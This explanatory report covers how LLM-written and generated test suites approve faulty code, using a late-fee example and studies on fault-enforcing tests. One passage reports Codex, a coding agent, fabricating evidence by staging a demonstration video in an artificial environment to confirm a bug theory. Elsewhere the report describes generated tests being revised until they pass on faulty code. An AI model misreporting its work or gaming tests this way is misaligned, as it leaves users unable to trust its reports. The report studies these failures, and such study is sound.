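# Tests that pass on wrong code: how generated test suites approve faulty programs, and when formal proofs do the same

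## Programs, tests, specifications and intent

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A single test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected value that the test's author wrote beforehand. The test passes if the two agree and fails otherwise. Many tests also need some setup first, such as a database with a few invented customers. The glossary entry in imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, which follows the international standard ISO 29119, lists similar elements: preconditions, inputs, actions and expected results. A test suite is a collection of tests that run together, and programmers commonly rerun the whole suite after each change to the code.

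A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop with little human intervention. In the series *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes the agent's ability to run the code it writes as its defining characteristic, which lets it confirm that the code works or keep changing it until it does. In a typical session, a person types a request, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, writes some tests, runs them, reads any failures and edits again. Willison also argues that automated tests are no longer optional in this kind of work, because the old excuse that they take too long to write and keep up to date does not hold when an agent can produce them in a few minutes.

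The same agent often writes both the code and the tests that check it. In the 2026 essay *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about testing finds the tests that agents write by default poor. One of them, the compiler engineer Em Chu, describes the standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". When Luu looked into the people who praised the tests, he found that they had done almost no testing before. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one engineer's circle, but a suite can, as Chu's remark suggests, look thorough to a reviewer and still pass a faulty program.

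### A late fee, the wrong way round

Suppose a library asks a coding agent for a function that computes late fees. Members pay no late fee. Everyone else pays 2 per day, up to a maximum of 20. The agent writes this:

```python
def late_fee(days, is_member):
    if not is_member:
        return 0
    return min(2 * days, 20)
```

Here `days` is the number of days the book is late, and `min` picks the smaller of two numbers, which enforces the cap of 20. The function is backwards because it charges members and nobody else. The agent then writes four tests. The first, `assert late_fee(3, True) == 6`, calls the function for a member who is three days late and signals a failure unless the answer is 6.

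| Days late | Borrower | Expected value in the test | Value the function returns | Fee the library wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | member | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | member | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 11 | member | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | non-member | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All four tests pass, but the expected value is wrong in every row, and a correct function would fail all four. A reviewer who saw only the test results would have no reason to object. The suite also looks careful, since it tests both kinds of borrower, includes one case exactly at the cap and another just past it, and executes every line of the function.

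### What an automatic check compares

The intent is what the library wants the function to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The program is the code. A specification states explicitly what the program must do in general terms, in ordinary language or in logic. Tests also state what the program must do, but they give the required answer for only a handful of inputs.

The software that runs a test suite compares the program with the tests. It cannot compare the tests with what the librarians intended, because it has no access to their intent. In the example, there was nothing wrong with the library's English sentence, but the agent misread it when turning it into code and expected values, and the test run used only the agent's version. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification for every permitted input, covers vastly more inputs than four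 tests can. But it too compares the program with an explicit statement that someone has to write.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a notation that distinguishes passing a test from being correct. In it, *p* is a program, *t* is a test and *s* is the specification, meaning the software's true requirements rather than the possibly flawed ones in a document. This report calls *s* the intent. The statement `corr(p, s)` means that the program is correct, `corr_t(t, p, s)` means that it behaves correctly on the one test *t*, and `o(t, p)` means that the test passes. Both statements about correctness include *s*, but `o(t, p)` does not, because whether a test passes depends only on the test and the program.

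Someone who concludes from a passing suite that the program is correct is therefore making two inferences. The first is from a few inputs to all inputs, which is the weakness Edsger Dijkstra meant when he said that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence. The second is from "the test passed", `o(t, p)`, to "the program did the right thing on this input", `corr_t(t, p, s)`. This inference fails for the late-fee suite because the function is wrong on the very inputs that the agent tested, so adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

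### Verification and validation

Engineers have long called these two comparisons verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether it is what people wanted. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* recommends his questions as clearer than the usual long definitions.

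Boehm's questions are better known than the formal definitions in the same article, which differ slightly from them. As UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduces those definitions, verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, while validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Both activities therefore rely on stated requirements, and a mistake in those requirements could survive both. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, extends validation beyond stated requirements. Verification proves that the product complies with each "shall" statement in its approved requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its purpose in its intended environment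 and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders, using tests under realistic conditions that reflect use by typical users.

NASA's wider sense is the useful one for the late fee. If the four tests count as the requirements, the function passes verification. Validation would happen when a librarian looked up a member with an overdue book and asked why the screen showed a charge.

Written requirements are still necessary. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, argued that without them testing is impossible, "because there is nothing to test against". He considered simple errors and omissions in requirements less of a problem than ambiguities that look definitive but allow conflicting readings, which people discover only much later. He recommended making every requirement testable, for instance by replacing "real-time response to status queries" with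 a limit of two seconds for one type of query and ten for another. This is good advice, but it would not have prevented the error in the library example. "Members pay no late fee" is about as testable as a requirement can be, yet the agent wrote tests for it with the condition reversed.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides if the output of a test run is right. In the late-fee suite, the oracle is the column of expected values. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to 1978 and the work of William Howden, whose *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* appeared that July. In a later passage quoted by the testing site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output. He said it could take many forms, including tables, values worked out by hand, simulated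 results and informal descriptions of the design.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a judge. Elaine Weyuker examined it in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), which deals with programs whose right answer nobody can practically determine in advance. She observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine, which can never exceed 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. A late fee of 25 would be wrong in the same way, since the cap is 20. But a fee of 6 for a member looks plausible, and a tester would have to know the library's rule to reject it.

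Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on the subject, from 1978 to 2012, by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, takes it from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from some other artefact, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. In 76 the oracle is implicit and catches only failures that would be wrong in almost any program, such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle and try to reduce the work for the person who must judge the output. An implicit oracle would miss the error in the late-fee function, which runs without crashing. Comparison with an earlier version of the library's software might have exposed the error, if that version had the rule the right way round.

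The survey also defines a standard for oracles, a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer but is unattainable except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In the notation of Staats and colleagues, soundness on a test is `o(t, p) ⇒ corr_t(t, p, s)`, and completeness is the reverse implication. They note that oracles in practice are rarely sound, because an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and miss faults in the rest. The late-fee oracle is worse because it checks the whole output and still accepts the faulty function on all four tests. It would also reject a correct function on all four, so it is neither sound nor complete.

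For most of the history of testing, human labour was the bottleneck. Barr and colleagues note that researchers had made many advances in nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs automatically, but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs. Where no specification or other automatic oracle was adequate, the last resort was a person who knew the informal expectations and the customs of the field.

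A coding agent still has to get expected values from somewhere, even though it seems to remove this bottleneck by filling them in as readily as inputs. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, distinguish oracles that capture a program's expected behaviour from oracles that capture its actual behaviour, which is what the code currently does. The agent in the library may have misread the request and worked out 6, 20, 20 and 0 from that misreading, or it may have run the function and copied the results. The tests would be identical, so nobody can tell from the file which happened. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, make the general point that what a passing test means depends on the information used to create it. A test written from the requirements before any code exists can be evidence that the program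 conforms to them. A regression test is meant to signal that existing behaviour has changed, and a tool may have kept it precisely because the current code passes it.

An agent can supply not only a test's expected value but also other evidence for its answer. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex gave several answers that could not be right, then named a plausible one. When Luu told it to prove or disprove the theory, it wrote a test and said the test confirmed it. It also made a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu could not reproduce the bug by hand. Codex had staged the demonstration in an artificial browser environment designed to produce that result.

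### Three different failures

Wrong expected values are only one way a passing test suite can mislead. It helps to distinguish three failures because they need different remedies.

- **A wrong expected value:** the test asserts an answer that nobody wanted, so the faulty program passes and a correct one would fail.
- **A test that cannot discriminate:** the test gives the same verdict on the right program and the wrong one, as a check that a member who is zero days late owes 0 would do here.
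- **A change nobody needed:** the new code may do exactly what its tests require, but there was no problem for it to solve.

All four late-fee tests are fault-enforcing, meaning that they pass on the faulty program and fail on the correct one. A fault-revealing test does the opposite, as a test that expected a fee of 0 for a member three days late would have done. A non-discriminating test gives the same result on both programs, even if its expected value is correct. Liang and colleagues describe a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without altering the original. A test that checks only the sorting can run every line of the code and still pass on a version that alters the original list.

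All three occurred in Luu's September 2026 experiment, described in *agentic testing*. He had agents write software for Zstd, a data-compression format, under 26 different instructions on testing or verifying their work, and scored the results with hidden tests. Agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving programs correct, wrote an ordinary test for one troublesome feature in 89 of 160 runs. Agents with no special instruction also did so in 89 runs, but the Verus group more often wrote incorrect results into the tests and did much worse on that feature. In other cases, agents forgot to reverse the order of a stream of bits, and their tests missed the error because the test data were palindromes, which are the same in both directions.

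The needless change came from an agent using Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a program for cases that break a rule. Alloy found such a case, and the agent added a safeguard to the real code. But the case depended on a number overflowing 8 bits. The real code used 64-bit numbers, which could not overflow on the inputs in question, so the safeguard only made the program more complicated.

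## Tests that record what the code does

A test can have a wrong expected value even if nobody misread the request. This happens when the code is faulty and the test's author, whether a person or a program, takes the expected value from the code. Many test generators do this by design, because they are meant to record the software's current behavior so that later changes show up.

### How a generated test gets its expected value

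Tools that generate tests with a language model commonly work in a loop:

1. The tool gives the model the source code, often pointing out lines that no existing test executes.
2. The model writes a test that reaches those lines. It needs an expected value, and if it has no other description of the behaviour, it works out what the code will return and writes that.
3. The tool runs the test on the same code.
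4. If the test passes, the tool keeps it. If the test fails, the tool either throws it away or shows the model the error message and asks for a revision.

The last step can turn a correct test into a wrong one. Suppose the model guesses from the name `is_member` that members should get better terms, and writes `assert late_fee(3, True) == 0`. This test is correct, but the faulty function returns 6, so the test fails with an error message that includes the 6. The quickest way to make the test pass is to replace the 0 with a 6, which gives the first test in the library agent's suite.

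A model can also copy the code's behaviour into its tests without running the code. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, gave GitHub Copilot a function called `find_sum` that adds two numbers and then wrongly adds 1. Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without executing them, produced five tests that assert the faulty results, such as 4 for the inputs 1 and 2, and 1 for the inputs 0 and 0. Mathews and Nagappan concede that the function's intent was ambiguous because it came with no description, but few programmers would take the name to mean anything other than returning the sum.

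Konstantinou and colleagues measured this tendency in 2024, on code from 24 Java projects. They showed models a piece of code and an assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases they had put a fault into the code. A fault does not change what the code ought to do, so the right answer stayed the same, but all four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty. The gap was widest in a later rerun with GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Given the whole surrounding class, it accepted 92% of correct assertions next to correct code and 65% next to faulty code. In a separate trial with GPT-4o-mini, a warning that the code might contain bugs made little difference.

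However, GPT-5-mini accepted most of the correct assertions even next to faulty code, so it did not rely on the code alone. Names seem to inform such judgements, since accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the researchers replaced descriptive names in developers' tests with labels like `test0` and `var0`. Names and comments therefore give the model some information about what the code is meant to do, but this competes with what the code does. Faulty code also affects whole tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults instead of 25%.

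Better inputs would not solve this problem. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi and Konstantinou (2026) had five models write both programs and tests. The tests often detected almost none of the faults. Some generated inputs triggered faulty behaviour, but the expected values did not expose it.

### The keep-only-if-passing rule

A test run on a faulty program and a correct one can have four outcomes. The names below come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026). The examples all concern a library member.

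| Type of test | On the faulty program | On the correct program | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 3 days late, expects 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 3 days late, expects 6 |
| Weak | passes | passes | 0 days late, expects 0 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 3 days late, expects 5 |

Weak and invalid tests are both non-discriminating. An invalid test may have a wrong expected value, as in the table, or fail for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file.

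If a tool has only the faulty program and keeps only the tests that pass on it, every test it keeps is either weak or fault-enforcing. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty program by definition, so the tool rejects it or revises it until it passes. A more capable model may write more fault-revealing tests, but the tool will not keep those either.

The rule is common. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, which is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that on average about half of the generated tests failed, perhaps mainly because the models had written wrong expected values. Being strict spares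 developers from investigating every failure, which would probably soon lead them to stop using the tool.

Mathews and Nagappan examined the harm the rule does when the code is faulty. They used three tools to generate test suites for 287 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory Python course in Singapore. Copilot did no filtering. CoverAgent, which follows the design of TestGen-LLM, discarded failing tests and told the model to avoid similar ones. CoverUp sent failures back to the model for repair. They then ran each finished suite on the faulty program and on a reference solution.

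| Tool | Finished suites | Fault-revealing | Fault-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 194 (68%) | 12 (4%) |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 0 | 171 (60%) |
| CoverUp | 91 | 0 | 62 (68%) |

The researchers also recovered the tests that the two filtering tools had rejected. CoverAgent had discarded 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution, and CoverUp had discarded 400 such tests.

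These percentages count whole suites. A single wrong expected value is enough to make a passing suite fail on the reference solution, so the share of individual tests that enforce a fault must be lower. Copilot may also have used a different model from the other two tools, so the filter may not be the only difference between them. The purpose of a beginner's exercise is easier to infer than that of most commercial code, so Copilot probably did better here than it would there. None of this affects the zeros, which the rule guarantees.

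Mathews and Nagappan found the same thing with a fault from a real project. From January 2016 to May 2019, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1, missing the initial dot. When they ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. Presumably the model had learned Morse code and generated tests with the correct sequence, which failed on the faulty code.

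### When recording the behaviour is legitimate

The practice is older than language models. Randoop, which builds Java tests from random sequences of calls, and EvoSuite, which searches for tests with an evolutionary algorithm, both take expected values from the current program and assume that it is correct. Randoop also looks for violations of general rules that the code should obey. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, point out that these tools' oracles miss failures that depend on what the particular program is supposed to do. If a program charged a late fee to the wrong people, the tools would record that as expected behaviour.

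Programmers also do this by hand when they inherit old code without tests. Michael Feathers, who wrote a well-known book on working with such code, gave these tests the name "characterization tests". In his procedure, the programmer writes an assertion that is sure to fail, reads the code's actual return value from the failure, and changes the assertion to expect that value. This is much like the generator's loop, but the programmer knows that the test is a recording. With enough of these tests, the programmer can reorganise the code and see at once if any recorded result has changed.

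Recording makes sense when people already trust or depend on the behaviour and the aim is to notice change. A billing program that has run for ten years may contain oddities that other programs now rely on, and its users have had ten years to report its other faults. If the library's fee function had charged the right people for ten years, copying its outputs into tests before a rewrite would be quick and sensible.

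Neither condition holds for code that an agent has just written. Nobody has used it, and the person who asked for it wants to know whether it works. Developers go wrong when they run a regression tool on a new change and treat the passing tests as evidence that the change is correct. A specification derived from finished code has the same weakness as these tests.

### Faults injected into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

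Charoosaei and colleagues studied this situation in October 2026. They collected 145 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from three large Python projects: SciPy, a library for scientific computing; Qiskit, IBM's framework for quantum computing; and pandas, a library for data analysis. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so the researchers treated the accepted code as correct. They then injected 60,780 faults by making small changes to it, such as swapping an arithmetic operator, reversing a comparison or changing a returned value.

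They then removed every fault that the project's own tests caught, reasoning that maintainers would not have merged such a change. To check that each remaining fault was detectable, they showed the correct and altered versions of the function to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They kept the fault only if, within eight attempts, the model could write a test that distinguished the two. This left 17,538 faults.

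For each of these, the same model acted as a developer's test generator. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that executed the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. An ordinary tool would have discarded any test that still failed after six turns. The researchers kept these tests to measure what such a tool discards, and ended up with 16,416 tests to classify.

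| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. The exact shares are uncertain because they vary so much between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests are more common, because in every project their interval lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

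Every test in the table comes from code with a fault that the project's own tests had missed, so the 8% to 17% range does not apply to generated tests in general. A test that passes on correct code cannot be fault-enforcing, and the study does not estimate how often real pull requests contain such faults.

The table allows an estimate of which tests a developer would have received from an ordinary tool. Once the tests that failed on the faulty code are removed, none of the remaining tests reveals the fault, and 21% of them in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforce it.

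Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it. By their figures, this would be useful but would raise many false alarms. Of the 5,389 tests that failed on the faulty code, 626 (about one in nine) revealed a fault, and the rest were invalid. The proportion would presumably be lower in ordinary use, since much of the code would have no fault to find. On the other hand, these tests still failed after several rounds of revision meant to make them pass, and the model may have edited other fault-revealing tests into passing ones in the process.

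The percentages are only a rough guide. The study used injected faults in place of real ones, and these small alterations probably over-represent simple slips in arithmetic and logic. The researchers inspected the fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many concerned obvious, unrealistic faults. They also kept only faults that the model could detect when it saw both versions, so the fault-revealing share is probably too high. The results also exclude faults that the projects' own tests had caught, which were about 44% of those that the researchers could test.

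The study also used only one small model. A stronger one might recognise more faults, or it might follow the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully, which the researchers think could make the problem worse. They tested neither possibility. The experiment does not separate the effect of the model's tendency to follow the code from that of the pressure to make the test pass. The researchers acknowledge that separating them would require evaluating generators that do not require tests to pass.

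### An inverted check in SciPy

One of the study's examples comes from SciPy pull request 20284, which SciPy's release notes list as an extension to the correlation function `pearsonr`. The injected fault inverts a check for a missing optimizer. An optimizer is a routine that searches for the best value of some quantity, and callers of such a function can usually either supply their own or leave it out and get a default. A simplified check of this kind, which is not SciPy's actual code, might look like this:

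```python
if optimizer is None:
    optimizer = default_optimizer
elif not callable(optimizer):
    raise ValueError("optimizer must be a function")
```

The first two lines install the default if the caller supplies nothing. The last two raise an error if the caller supplies something that is not a function. Suppose the fault changes the first line to `if optimizer is not None`. A caller who supplies an optimizer then gets the default instead, and one who supplies none gets an error, because the missing value is not a function and fails the second check.

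The generated test in the SciPy example calls the function with its default settings and asserts that an error occurs. It passes on the faulty code, which raises the error. Once someone corrects the check, the default call works and the test fails.

A reviewer could suspect this test without knowing any statistics, since a function that always fails on its default settings is of little use. Tests like this were common in the study. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Unexpected errors are therefore a good place for a reviewer to start, but checking them would not be enough, because among the tests that did not expect an error, there were still between 2.6 and 4.3 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one.

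### When someone fixes the fault

Most of these tests still enforce their faults after later changes to the code. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests. At each step they put the original fault into the newer code and ran the test on the versions with and without it. At the end, 86% of the tests in SciPy, 83% in Qiskit and 91% in pandas still passed only on the faulty version. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, came to detect their fault, because later changes made the faulty code crash.

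This result is not very surprising, because an expected value stays the same until someone edits it, and the projects' real developers never saw the injected faults and so could not fix them. The experiment shows that unrelated work rarely removes or corrects a fault-enforcing test by accident. It does not show how long such a test would last in a project where users were complaining about the fault. The developers' own later tests would have caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

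The researchers also simulated projects that merged one faulty change after another, with up to 24 faults present at once, which they describe as a deliberately adverse stress test. The other faults almost never made a fault-enforcing test stop accepting the fault it enforced. This happened in at most 0.37% of runs in any project.

Tests that record a fault make it harder to repair. Suppose a member complains about a charge, and a programmer finds the reversed condition in `late_fee` and corrects it. All four of the agent's tests now fail. The failures look just like a regression, which the tests are there to catch. To decide whether the new code or the old tests are wrong, the programmer may have to go back through the recent history of both. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) had already warned that such tests tend to inhibit repairs, because they fail on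 future fixes.

The tests do not show where their expected values came from, so four failures at once might persuade a cautious programmer to undo the correction. A coding agent told to keep every test passing might well do the same. If a comment marked the values as recorded output, the programmer or agent would at least know that the tests were never evidence of the library's requirements.

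## When code and tests share a misunderstanding

A test can also be wrong without copying the code's behavior. If the library agent misread the exemption for members before writing anything, its function and tests would both repeat the mistake, and every test would pass.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* calls this a common-mode failure, because code and tests written from the same misinterpretation go wrong on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading, which it could do by reading the first agent's code, for example.

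### What independence means

People who want a second check on a program usually hope that it will be independent of the first. In statistics, two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. For code and tests, the events are that the code gives a wrong answer on some input and that the test expects a wrong answer on the same input. They are independent if

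`P(test is wrong | code is wrong) = P(test is wrong)`

where the left side is the probability that the test is wrong on inputs where the code is wrong.

Suppose the code and the expected values are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of inputs. Even on those inputs, the test passes only if the two wrong answers match, since a function that returns 6 fails a test that expects 5. If all the errors come from one misreading, both are wrong on the same 10% of inputs, with the same wrong answer each time.

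Independent tests can still be bad. They may check very few inputs or contain many wrong expected values. But those wrong values tend to cause failures, which somebody then has to explain, whereas a test that shares the code's mistake passes.

An agent's code and tests can depend on each other in at least three ways. One is through a shared conversation. If the agent writes the tests after the code, the model works out the expected values with its faulty program, and perhaps the reasoning behind it, still in context. A new conversation removes that text, but the same model, with the same training, may repeat the mistake.

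The request can also be ambiguous, and then even a different model or a person may make the same mistake. The library asked for a fee of 2 per day without saying whether to count days when it is closed. If a book due on Saturday is returned on Monday and the library is closed on Sunday, the fee could be 2 or 4. Two careful readers might both choose 4, because "per day" usually means every day, and both would be wrong if the library counts only days it is open.

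### Tests written before and after the faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, published in July 2026, Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a model has seen the faulty code. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3. The tasks came from three sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ (164 short problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic tasks that draw on 139 software libraries). Every task comes with a description, a reference solution and tests.

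To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten solutions to every task. They discarded the correct solutions and the ones that crashed. They also discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because almost any suite would catch those. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The study therefore covers faults that are fairly hard to detect.

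The models then wrote tests under several conditions. They could repair tests that did not compile, but the tests did not have to pass, so the results were not affected by the pressure towards passing tests that complicated the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas experiment. The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one test in the suite revealed it.

In the main comparison, the researchers generated one group of tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. They generated the other group in a conversation that imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant, with a request for a program, the faulty program as the model's answer, and then a request for unit tests. The tests from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and the tests from the continued conversation detected about 14%.

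The gap appeared in all five models, and again when the researchers put the description and the faulty code into a single prompt in a new conversation. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code in one prompt | Continued conversation | Chain of thought | Self-verification | Summary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
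| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. The paper's stated averages for the continued conversation (11.7) and chain of thought (13.4) are each one point lower than the averages of the table's figures, so each of those two columns may have a misprint in one cell.

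The losses in the first two columns are similar, which suggests that the faulty code causes most of the loss and the rest of the conversation adds little. Tests generated from the code alone scored 15.1 points lower on fault detection, on average, than tests generated from the description alone. Adding the description to the code recovered only 1.9 of those points, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any model.

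The last three columns show methods that try to make the model reason more carefully while it can still see the code. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes any tests. In self-verification, it writes the tests and then answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them. In the third method, it first summarises the code in words. None of these methods removed the gap. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports a similar effect in reasoning tasks, where models with wrong drafts in their context made structurally similar errors, even with explicit signals that the drafts were wrong.

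The suites that detected more faults did not always have more tests or higher coverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger suite detected fewer faults. Line coverage was above 94% in nearly every condition and had no consistent relationship with detection. Tests from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, yet they detected it more frequently. The most likely explanation is that their expected values were better, although the researchers did not check these values directly.

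Vague descriptions alone produced better tests than full descriptions paired with faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues weakened the MBPP descriptions in three different ways, and tests generated from these detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests generated from the original description and the code. This is encouraging, but it does not cover the library's ambiguous "per day", because the faulty programs came from the original descriptions and so did not share the tests' vague wording.

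Tests written in a new conversation caught about 25% of the faults, but fully independent tests would not have the same catch rate. The new conversation removes the faulty code, while the model and the request stay the same. Some of the remaining faults probably escaped because the model misread the task again, and others because no test used an input that triggered them. The study's results do not show how many faults escaped for each reason.

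### Whether models trust their own code more

Huang, Zhang and colleagues had studied the same problem in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), using 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They took 470 tasks from three benchmarks and varied the information given to the models. Averaged over the benchmarks, tests written from the task description alone detected about 69% of the faulty programs. Detection fell to about 63% when the models were also given the faulty code, and to about 42% when they were given only the faulty code.

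Both studies found that faulty code makes tests worse. Adding it to the description lowered detection by 6 points in the 2024 study and 13 points in the 2026 study. The description helped far more in the 2024 study, where it raised detection by about 21 points for a model that could see the faulty code.

Huang and colleagues also concluded that models are less susceptible to errors in their own code than to errors in code from elsewhere. They measured test accuracy, the share of tests that pass on a correct program. Replacing correct code in the prompt with faulty code lowered accuracy by 8.5 points if the model had written the code and by 17.1 points if it came from elsewhere.

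That conclusion looks weaker in the results for individual models. Four of the 11 (Llama 3, CodeLlama and two versions of GPT-3.5) account for the whole difference. The other seven lost an average of about 9 points of accuracy with faulty code from other sources and about 10 with their own. GPT-4, one of those seven, also lost more with its own. The finding is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a current agent can test its own work.

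Much of the difference in detection probably comes from how the two studies chose their faulty programs. Huang and colleagues picked one at random for each task, while Konstantinou and colleagues picked the one that was hardest to catch. If a program is obviously wrong, a model may detect that it conflicts with the description and base its tests on the description instead. The conflict may be harder to detect when a program is right on nearly every input. Neither study tested this explanation, and one result in the earlier study is weak evidence against it, because GPT-4's tests tended to be better when the faulty code looked more like the correct code. But textual similarity is a poor guide to how often a program fails, since a single reversed comparison can make every answer wrong.

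The finding about a model's own code comes from comparing right code with wrong code from the same source, whereas the 2026 study compares wrong code with no code. A small drop in the first comparison does not mean that a model is good at testing its own programs, because a model that has misread the task may write the wrong expected values whichever program it sees. Konstantinou and colleagues may also have rarely tested models on their own code. They describe keeping one faulty program per task, and if they chose it from all five models' solutions, most models were usually testing a program that another model had written.

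### Programmers who made the same mistakes

The expected values in a test suite are in effect the output of a second program that someone ran in their head on a few inputs. Engineers have long compared separately written programs in N-version programming, where several people or teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Some supporters also proposed using it in place of a test oracle, by assuming that an answer is correct if two versions agree on it. Both uses depend on the versions rarely failing in the same way on the same input.

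*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

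The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Based on the individual failure rates, two or more programs should fail on the same input about 126 times in a million if their failures are independent. This happened 1,255 times, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance cannot explain. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

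About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. In one case, the students had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's problems. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people go wrong in the same places. This is a further source of dependence between programs, and it remains even if the request is clear and the programmers have never met.

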